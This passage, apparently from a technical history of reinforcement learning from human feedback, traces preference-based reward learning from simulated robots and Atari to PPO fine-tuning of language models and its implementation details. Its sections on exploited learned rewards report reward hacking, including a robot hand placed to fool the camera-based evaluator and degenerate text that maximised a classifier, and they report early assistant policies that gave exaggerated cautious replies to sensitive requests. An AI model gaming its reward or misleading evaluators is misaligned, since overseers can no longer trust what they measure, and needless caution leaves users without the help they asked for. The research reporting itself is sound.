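Most of these settings came from work with ordinary rewards, and the values of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ fall in the range that had worked best for two-legged running. With $\gamma = 0.995$, the reinforcement-learning algorithm counts rewards over roughly the next 200 steps, or 10 seconds for the cheetah. A person therefore judges 1.5 seconds of movement, and the algorithm works out which actions lead to good movement later.

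They adjusted only one setting, the entropy bonus for TRPO. With a fixed reward, TRPO explored enough without a bonus because small updates stop the policy from settling too quickly. With a changing reward, it can explore too little, because a policy that has already settled on one movement may never try another that now scores better.

The reward also needed normalising. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two total rewards, so adding the same constant to every step doesn't change the predicted preference, and the comparisons can't determine where zero is. Christiano and colleagues treated the scale as arbitrary too, and normalised the predictions to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation. On Atari, a standard deviation of 0.05 let them keep the learning rate and entropy bonus that worked with real game scores. With TRPO, the trust region already sets the size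 of each update, so the reward's scale mainly affects the relative weight of the entropy bonus.

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), a quarter of the comparisons for the simulated robot tasks were collected before training, from a policy with random weights. People were then asked for comparisons less and less often, at a rate that had halved by the time the policy had taken 2 million steps. The early labels give the policy a sensible reward to start from, and the later ones cover behaviour that appears only during training.

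OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* later released RL-Teacher, an implementation of the method with a reward predictor that plugs into any agent. RL-Teacher came with three algorithms, including PPO.

### Results on robots and games

The first experiments used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the policy and used only to measure its progress. Robot episodes normally end when the robot falls over, which reveals something about the goal, so the researchers replaced the early ending with a penalty that the policy had to learn about. They also covered the score on the Atari screen, and they dropped the penalty for large torques because a person watching a video can't see torque.

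On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched TRPO trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. Human labels were 50–100% as efficient as simulated ones, which always favour the clip with the higher true reward. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels did better than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The evidence for human labels is thin, because they were tested in only one run per task and one of the paper's authors supplied the labels for the cheetah and for a reaching arm.

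With 1,400 simulated labels, policies trained on the learned reward did slightly better than those trained on the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because the predictor gives credit to any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the policy gets useful feedback sooner.

The seven Atari games were harder, and the results with 5,500 human comparisons varied a lot:

- **BeamRider and Pong.** Simulated labels came close to or matched ordinary reinforcement learning, even with only 3,300 of them.
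- **Seaquest.** Simulated labels eventually got near the same level, but more slowly.
- **Q\*bert.** Simulated labels also got there slowly. With human labels the policy never passed the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.
- **Space Invaders and Breakout.** The policy improved a lot but never caught up.
- **Enduro.** Human labels beat A3C trained on the real score. Random exploration rarely overtakes another car in this driving game, and people rewarded any progress towards doing so.

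In most games, human labels did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) said in *Learning through human feedback* that the method did not work at all in Q\*bert and Breakout.

The most striking results came from tasks with no existing reward. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the one-legged Hopper robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the resulting backflip looked less elegant. The cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a policy learned to stay level with other cars in Enduro from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the results don't show that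 contractors could have taught the same behaviours.

Across the experiments, people saw less than 1% of the policy's experience. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36, while the computing cost roughly $25. Reducing the number of labels further would therefore have saved little money.

### How well the formula describes human choices

The Bradley–Terry model makes a testable assumption about how preferences fit together. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. If they also prefer B to C 75% of the time, the model multiplies the odds and predicts 9 to 1, or 90%, for A over C. If the real figure is 60%, no reward function can fit all three. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training then finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the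 data. The choice of which clips to show people therefore affects both the reward and how quickly the predictor learns it.

Another assumption is that people's preferences depend on the sum of rewards over a clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares this with a model based on regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. For example, two clips might have the same total reward, but in one the cheetah recovers as well as it can from an awkward posture, while in the other it starts in a good posture and performs worse than it could. The summed-reward model predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that people prefer the recovery. The regret model fitted real human choices better in that study, which left tests with deep learning to future work.

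If people do choose this way, a predictor that assumes they compare summed rewards learns the wrong quantity. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) identifies that quantity as the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for every other. Christiano and colleagues partly guarded against this by telling contractors to judge only what happened in the clip and, for Atari, to ignore how the policy had reached that situation. It is hard to know how closely the contractors followed those instructions.

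### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons are of little use when none of the policy's behavior is better than the rest. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very few rewards, most pairs of clips from early training are ties. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues therefore first trained the policy to imitate an expert player, using between three and nine recorded games. Then they trained it on a reward learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. Most runs used simulated labels.

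Ibarz and colleagues tested nine Atari games, and combining demonstrations with human comparisons beat imitation alone in at least seven. Without demonstrations, the policy made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. The combined method beat the expert in Pong and Enduro, which they call superhuman, but the Pong expert was weak, losing by an average of 8 points.

They also replaced the policy gradient with a form of deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the highest. Their comparison with the 2017 scores, without demonstrations, shows that the learning algorithm made a large difference:

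| Game | Deep Q-learning, 6,800 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |

They dropped the ensemble as well, because choosing clips by disagreement was no better than choosing at random and slowed training down.

### Policies that exploited the learned reward

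A reward predictor is only reliable for behaviour similar to what people have judged. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The policy later reached situations the comparisons didn't cover, and maximising the predicted reward sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally repeated endlessly. Leike and colleagues explain that the predictor's estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar situations, and training pushes the policy towards those where the estimates are too high.

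A trust region would not prevent this, because many small updates can still move the policy far from the behaviour that people judged.

In a stricter test, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward predictors from successful runs and used them to train new policies from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the real score collapsed. One cause was timing errors in the predicted reward, which was fairly accurate over 1,000 steps but less so over 25. In some games, a policy could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. Comparisons also give little information about how much better one clip is than another, since a clip worth 10 loses to a clip worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100.

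When people kept labelling during training, they could give lower ratings to behaviour that exploited a loophole in the learned reward soon after it appeared. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward predictor was frozen, although scores sometimes dropped temporarily in the other runs.

Continued labelling doesn't help if the labels reward the wrong thing. In Pong and Breakout, people favoured clips in which the paddle hit the ball, so the policy could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the policy became passive. A policy can also fool the person watching. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers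 fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

Training the original policy for longer can even make the learned reward worse for training a new one. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards for HalfCheetah from simulated comparisons. They varied the original policy's training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons the same. Longer training produced better original policies, but new policies trained from scratch on the frozen rewards did worse. This is probably because a good runner produces mostly clips of good running, so the reward predictor is trained on few examples of the clumsy movements a new policy starts with.

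In a small two-room environment, McKinney and colleagues found that new policies trained with the average of five reward predictors did at least as well as the originals, whereas many trained with a single predictor scored close to zero. Single predictors sometimes gave very high rewards to places the original policy had rarely visited, and averaging reduced those errors.

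## The same algorithm applied to language models, 2019–2022

After work on robots and Atari games, researchers at OpenAI tried learning from human comparisons on text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) started from GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had trained to predict the next token of web pages. The version they used had 774 million weights, over 100,000 times as many as the HalfCheetah policy, and chose each token from a vocabulary of 50,257.

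In the simplest tasks, the model received 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote the next 24. Hired labellers read four continuations and picked the most positive and happy one or, in another version of the task, the most vividly descriptive one.

The reward model began as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single score for the whole text, whereas the 2017 predictor scored every step of a clip. A small extension of the Bradley–Terry formula handled the choice among four options by setting the probability that a person picks option $b$ to $e^{r_b}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r_i}$ over all four.

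Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy with the PPO code from OpenAI's public library. They set the discount to 1, made four passes over each batch of 512 or 1,024 responses, and cut the step size to roughly 0.00001. They left the other PPO settings at the library's defaults, and the main change for text was in the reward.

### The penalty and where it came from

Instead of the reward model's score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the policy received

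$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\rho$ is the reference model. If a response is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference, the penalty subtracts $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, from its reward. The average of $\ln(\pi/\rho)$ over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence between the two models.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also supplies part of the task, since the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Finally, it "plays the role of an entropy bonus". The last point follows from splitting the logarithm in two:

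$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = \beta\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\rho(y\mid x)]$$

The first term is an ordinary entropy bonus. The second rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability, so the policy gains from variety only if the varied text is still plausible.

Ziegler and colleagues credit this penalty to two papers led by Natasha Jaques. It did not come from the work on simulated robots, where policies started from random weights and there was nothing worth staying close to. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues used rewards based on music theory to improve a model that had already learned to generate sequences from data. They treated that model as the "prior policy" and maximised reward minus the KL divergence from it. The mathematics came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pursues a reward while staying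 close to a given policy. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues worked on open-ended conversation, with 20,000 possible actions at each step. Both papers used variants of Q-learning, and Ziegler and colleagues moved the penalty into PPO.

Choosing $\beta$ was awkward, because runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds could end up at very different distances from the reference. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target KL divergence and let the software adjust $\beta$:

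$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 9, the error is −0.1 and $\beta$ falls by 1%. If the policy is at 15, the error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. This is the largest possible adjustment, so doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 adjustments. The adaptive penalty tested with PPO in 2017 doubled or halved its coefficient in one adjustment, but it limited how far the policy moved in each update, not its total distance from the starting model. The targets were 10 nats for positive text and 6 for descriptive text. Spread over 24 tokens, 10 nats is about 0.4 per token.

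### From one score to an advantage for every token

PPO needs an advantage for each action, but the reward model gives only one score per response. The penalty can be divided among the tokens, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Each token's penalty is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. The last token also receives the reward model's score. The critic and GAE then work as they do for a robot.

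Suppose the policy continues a story with "She smiled at nothing." and the reward model scores this at 0.6 for positive feeling. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the calculation is as follows:

| Token | Probability under the policy | Probability under the reference | Reward | Critic's prediction before the token | Residual $\delta$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
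| She | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.149 |
| smiled | 0.30 | 0.03 | −0.230 | 0.30 | 0.370 | 0.157 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.224 |
| nothing | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.069 | 0.90 | −0.331 | −0.236 |
| . | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The policy is ten times as likely as the reference to write "smiled", so the word receives a penalty of 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.230. The critic's prediction of the remaining reward rises from 0.30 to 0.90 after this word, so its residual is −0.230 + 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.370. The policy has become less likely than the reference to write "nothing", so that word receives a small bonus, but the prediction falls to 0.50. The full stop ends the text, so its residual is the final score minus the last prediction.

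The software then works backward, adding 0.95 times the next token's advantage to each residual. For "nothing" this gives −0.331 + 0.95 × 0.100 = −0.236, and for "at" it gives 0 + 0.95 × (−0.236) = −0.224. The residual of zero shows that "at" itself did no harm, but it still receives 95% of the negative advantage of "nothing", the word that followed. In other samples a better word follows "at", and if the critic is accurate, these positive and negative contributions cancel out over many samples.

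Finally, clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ gives the update an incentive to raise the probability of "smiled" from 0.30 only as far as 0.36, and to lower that of "nothing" from 0.02 only as far as 0.016. For "smiled", clipping depends on the change from 0.30, while the penalty depends on the difference from the reference model's 0.03. Over many batches, clipping would let the probability of "smiled" keep rising by about a fifth of its current value at a time, but the penalty for writing it would grow with each increase.

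### What the first experiments found

Ziegler and colleagues first tested the method with a reward they knew, a classifier trained to recognise positive product reviews. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score. Because they knew the reward, they could also estimate the highest score possible at each distance from the reference. PPO still scored well below that maximum after 2 million continuations, although longer training closed most of the gap.

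Training required far fewer choices when they came from real labellers. People preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 human choices to the original model's 88% of the time for positive text and 86% for descriptive text. Using 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. People also preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained on the review classifier 77% of the time. These are large effects, but the evaluators came from the same workforce that supplied the training labels, and the researchers had no estimate of how much results vary between training runs.

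They also tried training without the penalty, using only the review classifier as the reward. The samples they published all read "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", whatever the prompt. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus made the output more varied, but it was still gibberish, such as "Love this ride instantly". The classifier rated both policies' text 99.97% positive on average. Rewarding randomness alone doesn't help because most random sequences of tokens aren't language, whereas an Atari player that presses random buttons is still playing the game.

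One accident showed how well the penalty preserves fluency. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write what labellers liked least while staying close to natural language. The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only such text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

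Summarising was less successful. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 labels to train models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The summaries beat human-written ones in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit, but the models had mostly learned to copy, taking 98% of their sentences for news and 71% for Reddit straight from the source. Simply copying the first three sentences did slightly better with the same labellers.

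Copying made the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 29 accurate for news and 26 for Reddit, compared with 6 of 30 on each for the original model. The labellers' instructions penalised false statements but not copying, and copied text is quick to check. When choosing the best of four options, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labellers less than half the time. PPO had raised the reward it was given, but they concluded that the quality of the labels was probably the main limit.

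### Better labels and a separate critic

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit task with larger models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights. They first trained the models to imitate human summaries and used the resulting models as the reference. They collected labels in large batches, because collecting them continuously while the policy trained had made quality hard to control. They also trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their agreement. Labellers now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on which of two summaries was better, slightly more than the researchers agreed with each other.

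People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. Some of the improvement came from the new summaries being longer, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues' main change to PPO was to give the critic its own network, the same size as the policy and initialized from the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues had used a single network for the policy and the critic, with an extra output for the value prediction. Sharing a network is risky with a pretrained model, because the critic starts out inaccurate and its large early corrections change the weights that produce fluent text. In a direct comparison, separate networks reached a clearly higher reward but used much more memory.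 The reward model is a natural starting point for the critic because it already predicts the score of a finished summary and only has to learn to do so from an unfinished one.

They also lowered $\beta$ step by step to see how far the policy could move before the reward model stopped being useful. People's ratings improved at first and then fell while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually people liked the summaries with higher predicted scores less. At a KL divergence of 250 nats, one summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The post was by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, so the summary still conveyed the gist, but the same odd phrases appeared in summaries of unrelated posts. Ibarz and colleagues had seen the same kind of failure in Atari with frozen reward predictors.

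### Instructions and conversation

In 2022, OpenAI applied the same method to requests of almost any kind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the resulting InstructGPT models, which are versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. OpenAI then used PPO to train the policy on 256,000 responses to about 31,000 different prompts. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

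Ouyang and colleagues describe the setting as a "bandit environment", in which the policy receives a prompt, gives one response and the episode ends, so the whole response is a single action. But they applied the KL penalty to each token, trained a critic and used generalized advantage estimation, as Stiennon and colleagues had done with each token as a step. Policies of every size used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model and a critic of the same size initialized from it. A 175-billion-parameter reward model was less stable to train, which made it a poor starting point for a critic, and would have required much more compute.

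Training also damaged some of the model's existing abilities, such as answering questions about a passage and translating from French. Raising the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 2, which is 100 times the usual value, did not eliminate the damage in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the reward fell sharply. Adding ordinary next-token training on the original data during PPO worked much better. Some KL penalty was still useful, since people rated the models best with $\beta$ at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly at 0 and 2.

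Even with clipping, every run of the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter models without the added next-token training diverged when the step size was above 0.000008. PPO's usual step size on MuJoCo is 0.0003, but the networks are so different that this is only a rough comparison.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained conversational models with up to 52 billion weights. They weighted the KL penalty by a very small $\beta$ of 0.001. The KL divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1. A difference of 0.1 in the reward model's score corresponds to a predicted preference of only 52.5% to 47.5%. They thought the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

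This seems to contradict the earlier gibberish, but the reward models were different. A classifier of product reviews need not score broken English badly, while a large model trained on people's choices between conversations probably does. Bai and colleagues still found that their reward models became unreliable at high scores. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the score used for training rose above the other. Larger reward models were more robust.

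They also found that the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. The mathematics predicts this for small changes to the policy, because expected reward changes in proportion to the size of the change while KL divergence grows with its square. The pattern continued through most of training, which suggests that the policy stayed fairly close to the starting model.

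### The settings side by side

The table compares PPO's settings on MuJoCo with those in the four language-model papers. A dash means the paper lists no value among its PPO settings.

| Setting | PPO on MuJoCo | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount $\gamma$ | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GAE $\lambda$ | 0.95 | Library default | 0.95 | – | – |
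| Clipping $\epsilon$ | 0.2 | Library default | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| KL penalty $\beta$ | None | Adaptive for style; 0.03 and 0.1 for summaries | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Entropy bonus | None | Library default | – | – | None |
| Critic | Separate network | Shared with the policy | Separate, started from the reward model | Separate, started from the reward model | – |
| Passes over each batch | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1, 2 or 4 |
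| Longest response | – | 24 tokens for style, 75 for summaries | About 48 tokens | About 1,000 tokens | 128 tokens |

The values of $\beta$ are only roughly comparable, because the reward models' scores have different scales. The discount changed in every case, but $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, where the papers give them, are the same as for robots.

The number of passes over each batch probably matters more than it seems. On MuJoCo, PPO took 320 gradient steps before collecting new data, while InstructGPT took eight, each on a different part of the batch. In eight steps, the policy has little chance to move far from the version that generated the responses, so clipping has much less effect. Data was also less scarce, since the policy could generate as many new responses as the computing budget allowed. Bai and colleagues nevertheless found that more passes usually made training more stable.

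### Assumptions that came with the algorithm

The evidence that a critic helps was weaker for language models than for robots. Stiennon and colleagues showed that a separate critic works better than a shared one, but not that a critic works better than an average of the rewards. Prediction is also difficult for text, because the critic has to predict a response's score from the first few words.

Clipping relies on the probability ratio of the sampled action being a good measure of how much the policy has changed. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the ratio measures the change for one token but not how the probabilities of the other 50,256 have changed. Clipping also works unevenly for high-probability tokens. With a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because its ratio can't exceed 1/0.9, or 1.11. Its probability can fall to 0.72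 before clipping takes effect, which moves 18 percentage points of probability to other tokens.

GAE's settings, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, suited short responses. The reward model's score arrives at the last token, and that token's residual counts towards the first token's advantage with a weight of 0.31 in a 24-token continuation and 0.09 in a 48-token summary. In a 128-token reply the weight would be about 0.001. Beyond a few dozen tokens, the final score affects early tokens' advantages almost entirely through the critic's predictions, so any weakness in the critic matters more as responses get longer.

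Exploration received the least attention. Stiennon and colleagues, like Ziegler and colleagues, relied on the KL penalty to keep the policy from settling on one kind of answer. Bai and colleagues used no entropy bonus and almost no KL penalty, so they depended on the variety in the pretrained model. That was often enough, because an ordinary request has many acceptable answers and the pretrained model easily produces some of them. But earlier in the project, many of their policies gave nearly the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the balance of the reward, which made harmlessness easier to learn than helpfulness.

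## Which parts of PPO were needed, 2020–2024

Language-model researchers adopted all of PPO, including the clipped objective, the critic, GAE and a good deal of code that the 2017 paper barely mentions. Between 2020 and 2024, several groups tested which parts were needed, starting with experiments on simulated robots.

### How much of PPO's lead came from the code

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared the PPO paper with the code OpenAI released and found nine techniques in the code that the paper leaves out or treats as minor. The code divides rewards by a running measure of their spread, rescales the state readings, and caps extreme rewards, readings and gradients. It sometimes lowers the step size as training goes on. It uses particular starting weights and tanh activations. It also clips the critic's predictions, limiting how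 far each can move in one update.

Because of limited computing power, Engstrom and colleagues fully tested only four of the PPO techniques: value clipping, reward scaling, weight initialization and learning-rate decay. They trained Humanoid and Walker2d policies with all 16 combinations, using five random seeds and the best learning rate for each. Reward scaling, weight initialization and learning-rate decay each had a large effect, and PPO reached its best scores only with all three.

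"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" then separated the effects of the algorithm from those of the implementation details by adding the details to TRPO and removing them from PPO. TRPO can't use a decreasing step size, so it was given a KL limit that changed during training instead. Each score below is an average over at least 80 trained policies.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
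|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with the details but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Standard PPO beats standard TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without the implementation details, PPO trails by 56 points on Walker2d and leads by 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid, so by this measure the details explain the whole lead on Walker2d, 79% of it on Hopper and 60% on Humanoid. Adding them to TRPO instead closes about half the gap on Walker2d and 90% on Hopper, and puts TRPO ahead of PPO on Humanoid. The effect of the details depends on the algorithm, so no single percentage is right, but they clearly account for most of PPO's advantage.

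The last row seems to contradict the 2017 comparison, in which PPO without any limit on policy changes did worse than a random policy. The step size probably explains the difference. Schulman and colleagues kept it at 0.0003 for every variant, while Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings and chose step sizes 5 to 7.5 times smaller for the unclipped version than for standard PPO. Small steps can provide much of the protection against large policy changes that clipping is meant to provide. Clipping still seems to have helped on Walker2d, where the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

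Engstrom and colleagues also measured how far the policy moved in each update on Humanoid. The largest probability ratios regularly exceeded the clipping range, with or without the implementation details. The average KL divergence stayed under control, but without the details it rose slowly throughout training, while with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell. The size of PPO's trust region therefore depended partly on implementation details that were supposed to be unrelated to it.

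### A quarter of a million robot policies

For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues wrote a single program with more than 50 adjustable choices and used it to train over 250,000 policies on five MuJoCo tasks. In each experiment, they randomly varied one group of related choices and kept the rest close to PPO's defaults. They judged each option by the 95th percentile of its scores, which is roughly the best score a researcher could expect after trying 20 settings.

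GAE beat advantage estimates that use a fixed number of steps, and $\lambda = 0.9$ worked on all five tasks. Clipping the critic's loss hurt performance at every threshold tested, even though it was part of OpenAI's code. Normalising advantages within each minibatch, also standard practice, made little difference. Normalising observations was crucial on every task except Hopper.

The most surprising finding was how much the distribution of a policy's first actions affected training. Policies learned fastest when their initial torques were centred on zero, whatever the robot's posture, and had a fairly small standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.5 was best on every task except Hopper, where a larger one was better. Shrinking the starting weights in the policy's last layer raised the Humanoid score by 66%. Research papers rarely mention this choice.

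Andrychowicz and colleagues found that entropy bonuses and KL penalties didn't help much, except on HalfCheetah, where every kind of constraint helped and the exact strength hardly mattered. They suspect that PPO's objective already limits each update, and that a well-chosen initial spread of actions provides enough exploration. This is consistent with the 2017 PPO paper, which left out the entropy bonus on MuJoCo.

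Andrychowicz and colleagues (2020) found more support for PPO's clipped objective than Engstrom and colleagues did. It was the best of six objectives on four tasks and among the best on HalfCheetah, while the plain policy gradient did worse on all five. But their plain policy gradient also lacked the probability ratio, so it couldn't correct for changes in the policy over several passes through the same data. Engstrom and colleagues removed only the clipping. The two results are compatible if the ratio and small steps matter more than clipping.

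*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, published by Shengyi Huang and colleagues on the ICLR Blog Track in 2022, is a checklist for programmers. It has 13 general details, nine for Atari, nine for continuous control, five for networks with memory and one for policies that make several separate choices at once.

### Getting PPO to work on language models

In 2023, few groups outside the large laboratories could reliably train a chat model using RLHF with PPO. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, tested the usual tricks one at a time on a 7-billion-parameter model. With an ordinary version of PPO, the reward rose steadily and the training loss looked healthy, but people and GPT-4 did not like the responses any better. The policy had learned a few patterns that the reward model overrated. Responses also became longer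 and more predictable, and Zheng and colleagues found that these changes were a better warning sign than the reward.

Several findings from continuous control did not carry over to language models. Scaling the rewards made no real difference. Changing the width of the clipping range had little effect either, and clipping did not keep training stable the way a KL penalty did. Zheng and colleagues considered the penalty critical, although Bai and colleagues had thought it might be unnecessary. The entropy bonus worked only when its size was capped, and changing that cap by 10% made training collapse.

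The critic's starting point mattered less than earlier work suggested. Starting it as a copy of the reward model or of the language model gave similar results, though training the critic for a while before the policy made early training smoother. PPO failed when the policy started from a model that had not first learned to imitate example answers.

Zheng and colleagues' final recipe, PPO-max, combined a KL penalty, normalised and clipped rewards, a pretrained critic and some ordinary next-token training. It ran stably for 10,000 steps. On English prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, people preferred its responses 62% of the time and the imitation-only model's 5% of the time; the rest were ties. For helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. They say they aimed for stability rather than the best possible result.

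Shengyi Huang then made the same kind of list for language models. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) worked through OpenAI's 2019 code. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the Reddit summarisation experiment of Stiennon and colleagues from scratch, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, four random seeds, and the same step size throughout.

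Many of their details have no equivalent in a robot:

- **Dropout must be off.** With dropout on, the same token gets a different probability each time, which distorts both the probability ratios and the KL penalty.
- **Every summary needs an ending.** The reward model learns to score only the marker that ends a text, and its output at any other position is meaningless. A summary without the marker therefore gets a fixed score of −1, which also discourages rambling.
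- **Padding needs its own symbol.** Programmers often fill out short texts with the end marker. The software then ignores that marker during training, and the model never learns to stop.

With these in place, a GPT-3.5 judge preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. In two runs, however, the smallest model reached KL divergences of 50 and 85 nats from its starting point and wrote sentences without spaces. The reward model gave these summaries high scores, but the judge preferred them to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

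### The argument that language models don't need PPO

In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues at the AI company Cohere questioned the need for PPO, arguing that it solves problems that don't arise with a pretrained language model.

Noisy gradients and bad updates are risks for a robot policy that starts from random weights. A pretrained language model usually has only a few plausible next tokens, which should make its gradients less noisy and a critic less useful. Ahmadian and colleagues found that after the first token of a response, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model put about 60% of its probability on a single token and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of about 32,000.

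Peaked token probabilities might reduce noise in the policy gradient. For one choice, the average squared length of the gradient's direction term, measured at the network's output scores, is $1 - \sum_a \pi(a)^2$. This is almost exactly 1 for a policy that picks evenly from 32,000 tokens, 0.48 for a 60/40 choice between two, and 0.02 for a 99/1 choice. A token the model is nearly sure of therefore adds almost nothing to the noise. But a 60/40 choice still adds about half as much as an even pick from 32,000 tokens, so peaked probabilities alone don't prove that a critic is useless.

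The experiments are stronger evidence. Ahmadian and colleagues trained the Llama model on Anthropic's conversation data with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with each increase in $\lambda$, up to 1, where the critic is only a baseline. On MuJoCo, values slightly below 1 had worked best. The difference makes sense because the text is scored only at the end.

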